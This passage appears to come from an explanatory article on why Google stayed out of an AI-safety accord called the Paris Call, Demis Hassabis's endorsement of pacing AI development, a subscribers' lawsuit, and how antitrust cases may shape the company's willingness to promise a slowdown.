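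Google does not appear to have given a public reason for staying out of the Paris Call. The text would hardly have slowed the company down. The accord Pichai had already signed is firmer on outside testing, because it lacks the Call's qualifier "where appropriate". The shared alerts would have been a newer obligation, and Google may have preferred to deal with the US government, which did not sign either, but these explanations are guesses.

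Hassabis supports pacing, but Google has not made it policy. In October, Pichai called for common standards and independent evaluators, but not for pacing. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs DeepMind, seems not to have publicly supported or opposed Hassabis's endorsement. In their lawsuit, the subscribers treat Hassabis's post as Google's consent to a slowdown, although he had stopped running DeepMind day to day five weeks before he wrote it.

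Google also has more reason than its rivals to fear an antitrust case. A federal court found in April 2025 that it had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising market, and in September 2026 the judge put it under six years of outside supervision. Google is fighting a separate government case over its search business. Its lawyers would probably advise against any private promise to slow down, even if Pichai and Kavukcuoglu wanted to make one. Google could still ask Congress for a binding limit on every firm, or invite evaluators into DeepMind on its own.
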